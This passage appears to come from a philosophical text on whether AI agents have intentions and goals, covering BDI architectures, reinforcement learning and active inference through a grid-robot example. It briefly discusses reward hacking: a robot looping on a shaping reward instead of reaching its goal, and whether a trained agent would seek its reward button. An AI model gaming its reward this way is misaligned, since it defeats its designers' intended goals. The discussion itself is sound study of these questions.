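7. Act: it carries out the first move of the plan and looks again.
8. Reconsider: it checks whether it has reached B, whether B is still reachable and whether the plan still works. It may also reopen the choice between holes.

The first loop in the series makes no checks while a plan is running, so a robot that used it would drive all the way to B even if B closed after the first move. Payne adds the checks in stages, and they differ in what they can make the robot give up. If a crate blocks the row, the plan has failed but B is still reachable, so the robot keeps its intention and looks in the library for another route.

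In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, written with Pell and colleagues, Georgeff argues that a program should store its goals so that it can recover when a task fails. Ordinary software runs each task without storing the reason for it, so it can recover only in ways that a programmer foresaw. People who miss a train, by contrast, can find another way to travel because they remember where they wanted to go.

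### Bold and cautious robots

An agent that could never consider options that conflict with its plans would miss good opportunities. Bratman and colleagues therefore add an override, a set of conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway. They call an agent cautious when a conflicting option makes it reconsider its plans, and bold when it carries on without reconsidering.

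They illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie brings a new tube to replace the one in a faulty display, but finds on arrival that someone has turned the contrast down. Reconsidering the plan is worthwhile here because turning a knob is far easier than fitting a tube. In another version, Rosie discovers that the old tube is repairable, weighs repair against replacement at length, and correctly decides that repair is slightly better, but the deliberation takes more time than the repair saves. In a third, Rosie sees a spare tube of a slightly different type and ignores it, which may be the right policy even if the spare is a little better.

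The same thing can happen on the grid. Suppose the robot has just adopted B, with an expected value of 7, when hole C opens one square to the north. C is worth 8 and is certain to stay open until the robot arrives. A run ends at the first hole the robot reaches, so going to C conflicts with going to B, and the filter removes C. A bold robot therefore keeps B, while a cautious robot compares the two values and switches to C.

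Which robot does better depends on how much the comparison reduces the cautious robot's score. If the cautious robot loses 0.2 by thinking, it ends up with 7.8, against an expected 7 for the bold one. If it loses 1.5, it gets only 6.5 and would have done better to ignore C, even though C was the better hole.

No override can get every such case right. To be sure that deliberation will be worthwhile, the robot would have to know its outcome in advance. Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that a robot with a perfect override would not need to deliberate at all. The override therefore has to be a quick guess. Cariani describes one that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette used in a simulated grid world, where the agent reconsiders if a new hole is worth more points than the current one by more than a set threshold.

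That test would fail here. B is worth 10 points if the robot gets there in time and C is worth 8, so the difference is −2, and any threshold of zero or more excludes C. The test doesn't measure closeness or certainty, which are C's advantages. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is much better in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. Distance is one such respect, so the robot would consider C. Experiments on simulated grids have found that the best setting also depends on how fast the world changes.

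### Intention as a persistent goal

An override that takes little computation determines when an agent should reconsider, but a designer also needs to know when the agent may give up a goal. *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines intention by the conditions for dropping it. Payne reproduces the paper's story of a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie comes back without one, explaining that it intended to bring it but decided to do something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed, and it then brings the beer even after the owner has said "never mind". A third version smashes the last bottle on the way, because its specifications allow it to drop a commitment that has become impossible.

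Their central notion is the persistent goal, and Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition. An agent has p as a persistent goal if three things hold:

1. It has chosen that p will be true later, so that p comes true in every future that fits its choices.
2. It believes that p is not true now.
3. It will not give up this choice before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

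An intention to do something is then a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing one was about to do it. The belief condition excludes doing it by accident.

The third condition rules out the first Willie, which gave up while the beer was still available. To handle the second Willie, Cohen and Levesque allow goals that depend on a background reason, such as the owner's wanting a beer. Willie may drop the goal if it believes that the reason no longer holds. The bottle-smasher breaks another rule of the theory, that an agent may choose only futures that fit its beliefs. Willie believes that if it smashes the last bottle, no beer will arrive. As long as it has the goal, it chooses only futures in which beer arrives, so it cannot also choose to smash the bottle.

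That rule seems to cause a problem with side effects. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled, and believes that it will hurt, does not intend to be hurt. But if her choices must fit her beliefs, every future she chooses includes pain, so the pain meets the first condition. It fails the third because she is not committed to it. If she learns that the dentist has a good anaesthetic, she immediately stops choosing futures that include pain, although she does not believe that she has already been hurt or that she never will be.

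The definition excludes the pain only because her belief about fillings could change. If it couldn't, the pain would stay among her choices for as long as the filling did, and would count as intended under the definition. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, insist that believing something will happen, however firmly, should never amount to intending it.

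Munindar Singh found other problems in 1992, which Creel and colleagues describe and try to repair. One of them affects the robot, which moves east four times to reach B. After the first move, it believes that it has just moved east. It can then no longer have "having just moved east" as a persistent goal, because the second condition requires it to believe that this is not yet true. Its second move, considered on its own, therefore cannot be intentional. Creel and colleagues answer that an agent intends an action together with an expected result. The robot intends its second move to bring it to a different square from the first, just as a lumberjack intends each stroke of the axe to cut deeper than the last.

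Singh also objected that a persistent goal can come true without any help from the agent. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever. An agent that never comes to believe its goal is impossible can drop the goal only when it believes the goal has been achieved. If its beliefs about this are always correct, the goal must then have come true, even if the agent did nothing to bring it about. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not put off acting indefinitely.

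### Intention as a state of its own

Cohen and Levesque build intention out of belief, choice and time. Rao and Georgeff treat it as a separate attitude in their logic, with the same standing as belief and goal. They represent each way the world might be as a tree that branches towards the future. An agent's uncertainty appears as several trees, and its choices appear as branches within a tree. The robot has one tree in which B stays open and another in which B closes, and in each tree it goes east on one branch and west on another. A goal tree is a belief tree cut back to the branches the agent wants, and an intention tree is a goal tree cut back to the branches the agent has committed to. The agent intends whatever is true in all its intention trees.

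Every belief tree must have a matching goal tree, but an agent may also have goal trees that match nothing it believes possible. The dentist's patient, however firmly she believes that fillings hurt, can therefore have a goal tree in which the filling does not hurt. A goal must be true in every goal tree, so pain is then not one of her goals. The logic allows this correct result but does not explain it. The roles Bratman gave to intentions explain it better, since the patient does not look for ways of being hurt and would not think her plan had failed if the filling were painless. The logic also makes every agent intend every logical truth, for example that hole B is either open or not open.

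Treating intention as a separate state lets designers attach different rules for keeping it. Rao and Georgeff define three such rules. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it stops believing success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while it still has the goal.

| Event on the grid | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
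|---|---|---|---|
| Better hole C opens | keeps B | keeps B | keeps B unless C replaces it as a goal |
| B closes for good | keeps B | drops B | drops B |
| The owner cancels the trip to B | keeps B | keeps B | drops B if it drops the goal |

The logic requires an agent to believe that whatever it intends is possible. The blindly committed robot therefore cannot come to believe that B has closed for good, whatever its camera shows, until it believes that it has reached B. Rao and Georgeff also consider agents that mix strategies, such as one that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen.

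Rao and Georgeff's first theorems about these agents guarantee success whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, as they themselves observe. Singh later found the same flaw in Cohen and Levesque's theory. Rao and Georgeff improve on this with a later theorem, which shows that a single-minded agent will come to believe that it has succeeded if it does only what it intends and keeps believing along the way that success is possible.

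### The case for real intentions

A bold BDI robot contains a state that plays all three of the roles Bratman gave to intentions. The state "Reach B" makes the robot search its library for a route, excludes C from the options it compares, and persists when a row is blocked. If any state that plays these roles is an intention, the robot has one.

The evidence is also better than what we have for people, because an experimenter can open the program and change one store at a time. If she replaces "reach B" with "reach A" and leaves the robot's beliefs and values alone, a bold robot will turn west and look up routes to A, although B still scores 7.0 and A only 5.4. This experiment is impossible on the decision-theoretic robot, which she could send to A only by changing a probability or a utility. The BDI robot therefore has a third state that affects its behavior independently of its beliefs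 and values, and it passes the commitment test as well as the tests for tracking, target and dependence.

Some philosophers think human intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani replies that this matters little for artificial agents, because an intention does a different job in the design from a desire and would be worth distinguishing even if it could be built out of other parts.

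The argument applies only to some BDI programs. A robot that compares all the holes again before each move also stores "reach B", but the entry doesn't rule out any options, so the robot behaves like the decision-theoretic one. In the discussion that Georgeff and colleagues published, Pollack makes a similar point about PRS. The designer of a PRS application decides how intentions affect its reasoning, and she doesn't have to follow Bratman. We therefore can't tell whether a program has anything like an intention just from knowing that it was written in a BDI language.

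### McDermott's charge

In a 1976 paper, the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked his colleagues' habit of naming parts of a program "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then assuming that the program understood things or had goals. He called such names wishful mnemonics. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he advises a researcher to call the main loop "G0034" instead and see whether anyone still believes that it implements part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, gives another example from McDermott's paper, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two named nodes. Renaming one of the nodes G1073 makes the program look much less impressive.

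BDI programs are an obvious target for McDermott's criticism, since their three main stores are named after mental states. We can apply his test by renaming the stores G1, G2 and G3 and giving the robot to an engineer who has never heard of BDI. She would find that camera readings overwrite G1 and that G2 lists several outcomes that cannot all happen. An entry in G3 stays there for many moves, determines which recipes the robot looks up and stops it from comparing other outcomes. From these differences she could work out which store was which. In the cautious robot, however, she would find that G3 does almost nothing, and McDermott's suspicion would be right.

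Researchers working on Soar, a program design based on cognitive psychology, came close to doing this test without meaning to. Soar works by selecting "operators", which Milind Tambe, in the discussion published by Georgeff and colleagues, maps onto intentions. Like an intention, a selected operator limits which new operators the program considers, and the program may keep it until it is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant.

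The renaming test raises more doubt about the contents of the stores than about the stores themselves. HAPPINESS was an empty symbol because nothing connected it to anyone's being happy. The robot's symbol for B is better connected, because the camera changes what the robot records about B, and the wheels take the robot to B when the symbol is in the intention store. McDermott's charge has much more force against a program that receives all its facts from a keyboard and only prints its decisions, because its symbols are connected to things through the people who type the facts and read the decisions.

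### Who wrote the plans?

One could also object that the programmer did the means-end reasoning and the robot only looks up the answer in its plan library. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reports that most BDI systems use plans that already exist when the program starts and do not compute new ones. The four moves east, for example, were in the AgentSpeak recipe before the robot had any goal.

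A robot isn't shown to lack intentions merely because programmers wrote its recipes. People also get most of their recipes from others, and a cook who follows a cookbook still intends to make dinner. Bratman and colleagues distinguish the recipe from the adopted plan for this reason. A plan becomes the agent's intention when the agent adopts it and reasons from it, whoever wrote it. A recipe may also contain further goals, for which the robot has to find other recipes, so the robot may follow a course that no programmer wrote out in full.

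The objection is stronger when applied to what counts as success in the program. In many BDI languages, a goal only triggers a recipe, and the program treats the goal as achieved once the recipe finishes. A robot of this kind makes four moves east and marks "reach B" as achieved, even if its wheels slipped and it is one square short. It fails the target test, although the word "reach" appears in its code, because nothing in it represents being at B as the condition to meet. Other languages store the outcome itself and compare it with the robot's beliefs. A robot written in one of these would detect that it had stopped short and try again.

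A fixed library also limits what the robot can do with an intention. If a crate blocks the row and no recipe includes a detour, the robot is stuck, even if it has a complete map. Some BDI systems include a planner that can build a new route from descriptions of the individual moves. In those systems, the robot has to solve a problem that the programmer has not already solved in order to carry out its intention, which is closer to what Bratman had in mind.

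### The Little Nell problem

McDermott also raised a problem about how a program's intentions interact with its beliefs, which Thomason (2016) retells in *The Little Nell Problem*. Little Nell is tied to the railway tracks, and a train is coming. Dudley learns of this, sees that he has time to reach her and untie her, and forms the intention to do so. Because he is resolute, he can be confident that he will carry it out, so he can conclude that Nell will be safe. But if she will be safe, he doesn't need to rescue her, so he drops the intention, which was his only reason for thinking that she would be safe.

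A robot could get into the same loop. It forms an intention to go to B, predicts that it will be there in four moves, records that the goal is taken care of and deletes the intention. On the next cycle it has no intention to go to B, so it forms one again and repeats the process without ever moving.

Cohen and Levesque's definition blocks the first step. An agent may drop a persistent goal if it believes the goal is already true, but Dudley believes only that Nell will be safe later. Many BDI programs avoid the loop in the same way, by checking whether the robot is at B now. But this rule can be too strict. Suppose Dudley sees that someone else is already untying Nell and is sure to finish in time. He must keep his goal because she is not safe yet, although he has no reason left to run.

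Dudley needs a way to distinguish "she will be safe because I am going to rescue her" from "she will be safe anyway". Rao and Georgeff partly provide one. Their agent believes it will succeed if it does what it intends, and can also work out that it may fail if it does something else. Its confidence depends on the intention, so being confident gives it no reason to drop the intention. To apply this in general, a program would have to record which predictions depend on which plans, which the basic control cycle does not do. Thomason was still proposing a solution more than thirty years after McDermott posed the problem.

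This shows that a separate intention store is not enough to keep the robot committed, because commitment also depends on how the belief store treats the robot's own future actions. It does not show that BDI programs lack intentions. People rarely make Dudley's mistake, and a program that made it would have a state that failed to do the main thing intentions are for.

### Learned beliefs, goals and plans

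In the classic systems, people wrote the recipes and the rules for updating beliefs, and nothing in the cycle changed either with experience. The organisers of the discussion in Georgeff and colleagues listed this as a limitation of the model. Pollack replied that Bratman's claim allows such an agent to learn but does not cover how it would do so.

Researchers have since added learning at every stage. Agiollo and Omicini report dozens of new frameworks a year and sort the work by whether a trained model supplies the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. In many of these systems, the model handles a perceptual task that would be hard to write as explicit rules. On the grid, a network could turn camera images into the belief that B is open, and could learn from past runs that B stays open seven times in ten. Other researchers propose using generative models to manage goals and intentions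 as well.

Learned perception helps answer McDermott's charge, because training on images connects the symbol for B to the hole more directly than a programmer's typing does. Learned plans help answer the objection about the library, because if the robot finds its own way round the crate by trial and error, no programmer did that part of the reasoning for it.

However, Agiollo and Omicini's survey includes systems whose builders never used BDI terms, as long as their parts at least roughly match those of a BDI architecture. For example, it counts the text in which a language-model agent keeps its knowledge of the world as a store of beliefs. McDermott's test applies to labels added from outside too. A paragraph headed "current plan" is an intention only if the system's later choices depend on it and it rules out other options.

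Agiollo and Omicini also worry about what they call eliminativism, a trend in which developers replace separate beliefs, goals and intentions with a single trained model. They object on engineering grounds, because they think systems without these parts are harder to design well. The trend also removes the best evidence of intention that BDI programs offer. In a robot with an intention store, an experimenter can find the intention "reach B", change it and watch the robot turn. If one network maps camera images to movements, she first has to find out whether it contains any such state.

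## Reinforcement learning: goals that come from reward

In reinforcement learning, a robot can learn to go to hole B by trial and error, guided by rewards its designer supplies, even if nobody has written a recipe for getting there. The finished program may contain only a table of numbers or the weights of a network, with no store labelled "goals", so if the robot has a goal, we have to work out where that goal is.

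### States, rewards and policies

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

1. States: the squares the robot can occupy.
2. Actions: moving north, south, east or west.
3. Transition probabilities: P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. On our grid a move east always takes the robot one square east, so every probability is 0 or 1.
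4. Rewards: entering A pays 6, entering B pays 10, and every other move pays 0.

"Markov" means the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. To keep the numbers simple, both holes now stay open.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. Like a strategy in game theory, it covers squares the robot may never visit. The robot should find a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

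G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, heading for A has a return of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, because the reward comes on the second move. Heading for B has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, because the reward comes on the fourth. The robot should therefore go to B, but A would be better if γ were below about 0.77.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and making the best choices afterwards. At the start, moving east has a Q-value of 7.29. Moving west has a Q-value of about 5.9, more than the 5.4 for a trip to A, because after one step west the robot would do best to turn round and head for B. From there, B is five squares away and worth 6.56, while A is next door and worth only 6. The Q-value of moving west is therefore not the value of going to A, which matters when we look for the robot's goal.

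### How credit passes back

The robot has to estimate these values from experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, changes one estimate after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The robot has just taken action a in state s, received the reward R and arrived in state s′. The term max Q(s′, a′) is its current estimate of the value of the best move from there, and R + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the value of the last move. The bracket contains the difference between the new estimate and the old one, called the temporal-difference error. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

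The robot can therefore learn before it knows how a run will end. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas compares this to forecasting Saturday's weather. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, a forecaster can lower Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday.

Suppose that every estimate starts at 0, that α is 0.5, and that the robot happens to go straight to B on its first four runs. Its estimates for moving east change as follows:

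| | Four squares from B (start) | Three squares | Two squares | One square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After run 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After run 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| After many runs | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first run, only the last move brings a reward, so only its estimate changes. On the second run, the robot reaches the square next to B, where its estimate for moving east is now 5, and raises the estimate for the previous move to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The reward's effect on the estimates moves back one square per run and reaches the start on the fourth.

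If the robot had found A first and always taken the move with the highest estimate, it might never have found B. Designers therefore make it try a random move now and then. The estimates approach the true Q-values as long as the robot keeps trying every move in every square and the learning rate falls at a suitable rate.

### Where the beliefs are

Q-learning is a model-free method. The trained robot detects which square it is on and stores a number for each move from there. It has no record of where hole B is, or even that a move east leads to the next square.

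Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, argue that value estimates are nevertheless representations. In their view, a representation may stand for the expected outcome of an action and may serve to guide choice rather than describe the surroundings. The robot's 7.29 fits this account because it stands for future reward, would be wrong if someone moved B overnight, and makes the robot go east. But it does not represent hole B, since a hole worth 8.1 and two squares away would have produced the same number. Because the number combines the hole's distance with its reward, an experimenter cannot change what the robot takes to be true without also changing its target, and the robot has no separate state that the target test could detect.

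A model-based learner stores what its actions do separately from what reward to expect. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes an algorithm called R-Max that keeps one table of the state each action leads to and another of the reward expected in each state. To choose a move, it calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the best one. A robot that looks four moves ahead finds both holes and goes to B, while one that looks two moves ahead finds only A and goes there.

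Rusanen and colleagues point out that a system with such a model can also judge options it has never tried. If the robot has learned the layout of the grid on its way to B, it can work out a route round a crate it has never had to avoid. A Q-learner would have to bump into the crate and relearn its values by trial and error.

Sometimes the robot cannot tell which state it is in. Researchers call this problem a partially observable MDP. The robot keeps a probability for each possible state, and the set of these probabilities is its belief state. Suppose that A is certainly open, that B is open with probability 0.7, and that a trip to a closed hole ends the run with nothing. Heading for B is worth 0.7 × 7.29 = 5.1, so the robot should go to A. Now its camera indicates that B is open. The camera does this 90% of the time when B is open and 20% of the time when B is closed, so the probability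 that B is open rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06) = 0.91. Heading for B is then worth 6.7, and the robot should go east. The belief state passes the tracking test more clearly than anything in the Q-learner, because it concerns the hole itself and changes with the evidence while the rewards stay the same.

### Is reward the goal?

The entries in the model-based robot's reward table are predictions, which makes them more like beliefs than goals, even though changing the entry for B from 10 to 3 would send the robot to A. According to *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an agent of this kind cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical situations, so it has to predict rewards from those it has already received. If the reward at B drops to 3, experience corrects the entry, just as a camera reading corrects a belief. But experience never corrects the rule that the robot should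 choose the sequence with the most reward.

This suggests that the robot's real goal is reward itself, and many researchers would agree. Haas reports that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, think we can describe everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. They call this the reward hypothesis. This view has the advantage of separating ends from means. In Haas's example, drinking coffee is rewarding and grinding the beans is not, but grinding has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee. Likewise, only the holes on the grid give any reward, but the learned values of 8.1, 9 and 10 along the row make the approach to B valuable too.

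*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among three assumptions that researchers should rethink. One difficulty is that people often mix means with ends when they write reward functions, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. A designer who wants the robot to reach B might encourage it by adding a reward of 3 for entering the square next to B. Stepping out of that square and back in forever has a return of about 14.2, while going into the hole has a return of 10, so a well-trained robot would never reach B.

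That example shows only that the reward function may differ from the designer's goal, but it could still be the robot's goal. A stronger objection is that the reward function lies outside the robot. Rusanen and colleagues explain that an agent must not be able to set its own rewards, or it could get the maximum by treating every event as a success. Engineers also often stop the training and use the system with a fixed policy. The robot then receives no rewards, but it still goes to B. The standard theory of action requires a goal to be among the causes of the movement, and here reward is a cause only in that it shaped the robot in the past.

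Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has turned this into a general argument that reward is not what a trained agent aims at. When reward arrives, the algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins as it does this, so the training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish, pick it up and put it away. If it later discovers that the button causes the strengthening, it would not necessarily try to press the button, because nothing in its training has made it choose actions because they lead to button presses. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a discussion forum, asks how widely Turner's argument applies.

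Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so some people reply that it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and nothing else around is red, then training favours robots that seek reward, that object or red things. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people mostly want other things.

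The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner and Gwern are both partly right, because whether reward is the target depends on the algorithm. Turner's argument was mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model or a search. The model-based robot predicts the reward of each sequence and picks the highest, so it looks for reward whenever it makes a choice. The Q-learner falls in between. Its numbers are estimates of reward, but once they are fixed, nothing makes the robot check whether reward still arrives. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it.

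de Font Reaulx, in slides for a 2026 symposium, proposes separating the two jobs that reward does in an ordinary MDP, where it both teaches the agent and serves as its target. In the alternative model, something else determines what is valuable to the agent, and rewards are only evidence about it. The agent can then also change its values by reasoning. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, before taking a bite. The ordinary Q-learner can't do this, because it has to eat the doughnut first.

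### The devaluation test

Psychologists use devaluation tests to tell from behaviour whether an outcome is guiding an action. They train an animal to obtain something, make that thing worthless, and see whether the animal stops working for it before the work has produced the now worthless thing.

We can run the test on two trained robots that both go to B. Before the next run, we change B so that entering it gives no reward, and we tell both robots. We do this in the model-based robot by changing one entry in its reward table from 10 to 0. The robot then searches again, calculates that B is worth 0 and A is worth 5.4, and goes west on its first move.

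The model-free robot has no entry for the reward at B. Its value for moving east from the start is still 7.29, so it goes east. When it arrives and gets nothing, it lowers its estimate for the last move from 10 to 5. Its estimate for the first move has not changed, so on the next run it sets out for B again. The reduction has to spread back along the row to the first move, in the same way as the credit did.

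A robot can have a model and still fail the test. If it had used its model once to calculate a policy and then followed that policy, it would go east too. We should also give the robot the news before it sets out, so that we test for habit rather than commitment. A bold BDI robot already on its way to B might carry on because it had adopted an intention and did not reconsider, even though it would choose A on the next run.

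The test was originally for rats. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third session, the injected rats refused the pellets. The next day the lever was back, but pressing it delivered nothing. The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start, although they had never been sick after pressing the lever. They seem to have combined two facts, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are bad.

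In a second experiment, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. Making the pellets nauseating greatly reduced pressing in the first group but had little effect on the second. With long practice, pressing had become a habit that the lever triggered whether or not the rats still wanted the pellets.

According to Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, researchers used reinforcement learning to make this distinction precise, treating habits as model-free learning and goal-directed action as model-based learning. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that animals have both systems and use whichever is more reliable at the time. A model is useful early on because the animal can use it to plan from a few observations. After long experience, the values stored by model-free learning are accurate and quick to use, whereas a long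 search through the model can go wrong wherever the model is slightly inaccurate.

Two-stage tasks, in which a person's first choice affects which options they get at the second stage, provide another kind of evidence. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* points out that people's first choices often reflect both the rewards of the later options and how likely each first choice is to lead to them. Someone who only repeated choices that were rewarded last time would ignore those probabilities. The results suggest that people use a model of the task, but they don't show whether anyone commits to a plan and sticks to it, as Bratman's theory requires.

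Systems without a model of their environment may also have goals. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, an online post, tentatively links goal-directedness to model-based reinforcement learning. In reply, a commenter notes that model-free systems play complicated video games to a very high standard and appear to pursue victory over long periods. The commenter suggests a spectrum between habit and goal-directed thought, and gives the example of a program that gets out of mazes by always keeping a hand on the right-hand wall. The program has no model of the maze, but it does seem to be trying to get out.

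The label "model-free" also describes the training method, not necessarily the trained agent. A table of Q-values cannot contain a hidden model of the environment, but a large network can, and researchers have found signs of planning inside some networks trained with model-free methods. For such a network, the devaluation test is more informative than the algorithm's name.

### From Dretske's bird to Butlin's Atari player

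The devaluation test asks whether a system represents the outcome it is working towards. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a system could act for less than this, provided that it had learned its behaviour in the right way. For Dretske, an action is behaviour that thought governs. A type of output counts as action if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has an internal state that goes with some feature of its surroundings.
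2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with that feature.

A bird can learn to eat red pellets. When it sees one, its visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks at the pellet, likes the taste, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. It learns this only because the state occurs when red pellets are in view. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, and that it causes pecking because of what it represents.

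Dennett asked why learning should matter, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. One answer is that without a learning requirement, a thermostat would qualify, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying on its own but accepts the requirement for the sake of argument, because he thinks Dretske's theory has a different fault, which is that it is too permissive.

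His counterexample is AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet receives an image and assigns a probability to each category. The training algorithm then uses the correct label to adjust the network's weights so that the correct answer is more likely next time. After enough images, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to answer "panda". Training gave the pattern this effect because it correlates with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but although it performs a function, as a heart does, it does not seem to be pursuing anything.

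Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games at about human level. DQN receives the pixels on the screen, chooses a joystick movement or button press, and gets changes in the score as its reward. It learns by a version of Q-learning. Unlike AlexNet, which is trained with the right answer for each image, DQN is never given the right move. Its moves also change what appears on the screen, whereas AlexNet's answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next. To score well, DQN has to learn moves that earn no points immediately but let it score later.

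Butlin therefore amends Dretske's theory so that an entity is an agent if and only if it responds selectively to its inputs as a result of learning that is sensitive to instrumental value. Learning is sensitive in this way if it is influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and if it serves to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. Q-learning meets these conditions by spreading credit backward, and R-Max meets them by searching forward. The robot that learned to go to B is an agent whichever method it used, because it moves east from the start for the sake of a reward three moves later.

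Butlin does not count some reinforcement learning systems as agents, because they can learn without learning to use the effects of their actions. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a program has to find which of several levers gives the most reward, but pulling one has no effect on the situation it faces next.

Butlin also uses the theory to explain where goals come from. Many philosophers of biology think the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood in the past is why hearts exist today. Learning can create functions in a similar way, by keeping the features of a system that have good effects. If the learning also takes account of how each output leads to later inputs and rewards, we can explain what the whole system does by its contribution to reward over an episode. Butlin says that the system itself then has a goal, rather than just parts with functions. He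 can therefore answer the ownership test by saying that, although a designer chose the reward, the robot goes east because of its own history of trial and error.

### Does history matter?

Suppose we record what the trained robot does on every square and use supervised learning to train a second robot to copy it. The copy makes exactly the same moves, yet Butlin says it is not an agent, because instrumental value played a part only in the original's training. A critic could answer that the two robots now behave identically, and that agency ought to depend on what a system is like rather than how it was trained.

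Butlin considers a version of this objection that would define action by its immediate causes, such as reasoning at the time. He replies that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before it responds, so it would be hard to distinguish them by immediate causes. He also accepts that, on his view, a "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. But a trained system whose learning has been switched off remains one, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

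The reply works against someone who thinks that DQN is obviously an agent and AlexNet obviously is not, but it has less force against someone willing to deny that DQN is an agent. A harder case for Butlin is a robot that searches a map written by its designer. It can work out a new route round a crate and turn to A as soon as it is told that B is worthless. Butlin holds that such planners are not agents, because they have learned nothing and have little independence from their designers, but that the Q-learner is an agent, even though it carries on towards a worthless hole.

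*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) would draw the line elsewhere. It takes the essential property of agency to be the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. The two theories apply to our robots as follows:

| Robot | Turns to A when told B is worthless | Agent by learning history (Butlin) | Agent by modelling outcomes (*Agency as a functional kind*) |
|---|---|---|---|
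| Learns a Q-table | no | yes | no |
| Learns a map and searches it | yes | yes | yes |
| Searches a map from its designer | yes | no | yes |
| Copies the Q-learner's moves | no | no | no |

The disagreement is less sharp than it looks in the table. Butlin's account is about when a system has a goal of its own. He says explicitly that it does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way and not from habit. The devaluation test shows whether a system uses a representation of the goal when it chooses. A robot could meet either condition without the other. Intention in Bratman's sense seems to need at least the second, because an agent can't work out the means to an outcome that it does not represent.

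Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but that those that use a model to search forward can do something more, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons. This fits Davidson's account of a reason as a desire paired with a belief. The model-based robot goes east because its reward table gives B a 10 and its map shows that four moves east lead there. If either of these changes, the move changes too. The Q-learner has only the value 7.29 for going east, which records that the move has been worthwhile but not why.

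Even the model-based robot has made no commitment. If it searches again on every square, it keeps heading for B only while B ranks highest, as the decision-theoretic robot does.

### Active inference: preferences as probabilities

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, does not use a reward function. Its agents have a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce what they observe. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that such agents have both beliefs and desires. The beliefs are probabilities for the hidden states, which the agent updates with new evidence. The desires are a second set of probabilities, which are higher for the observations the agent prefers.

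On the grid, we can read the robot's utilities as logarithms of probabilities. B is worth 4 more than A, so the robot's prior probability of observing that it is in B is e⁴ (about 55) times as high as that of observing that it is in A. It then looks for actions that should make its observations match these priors.

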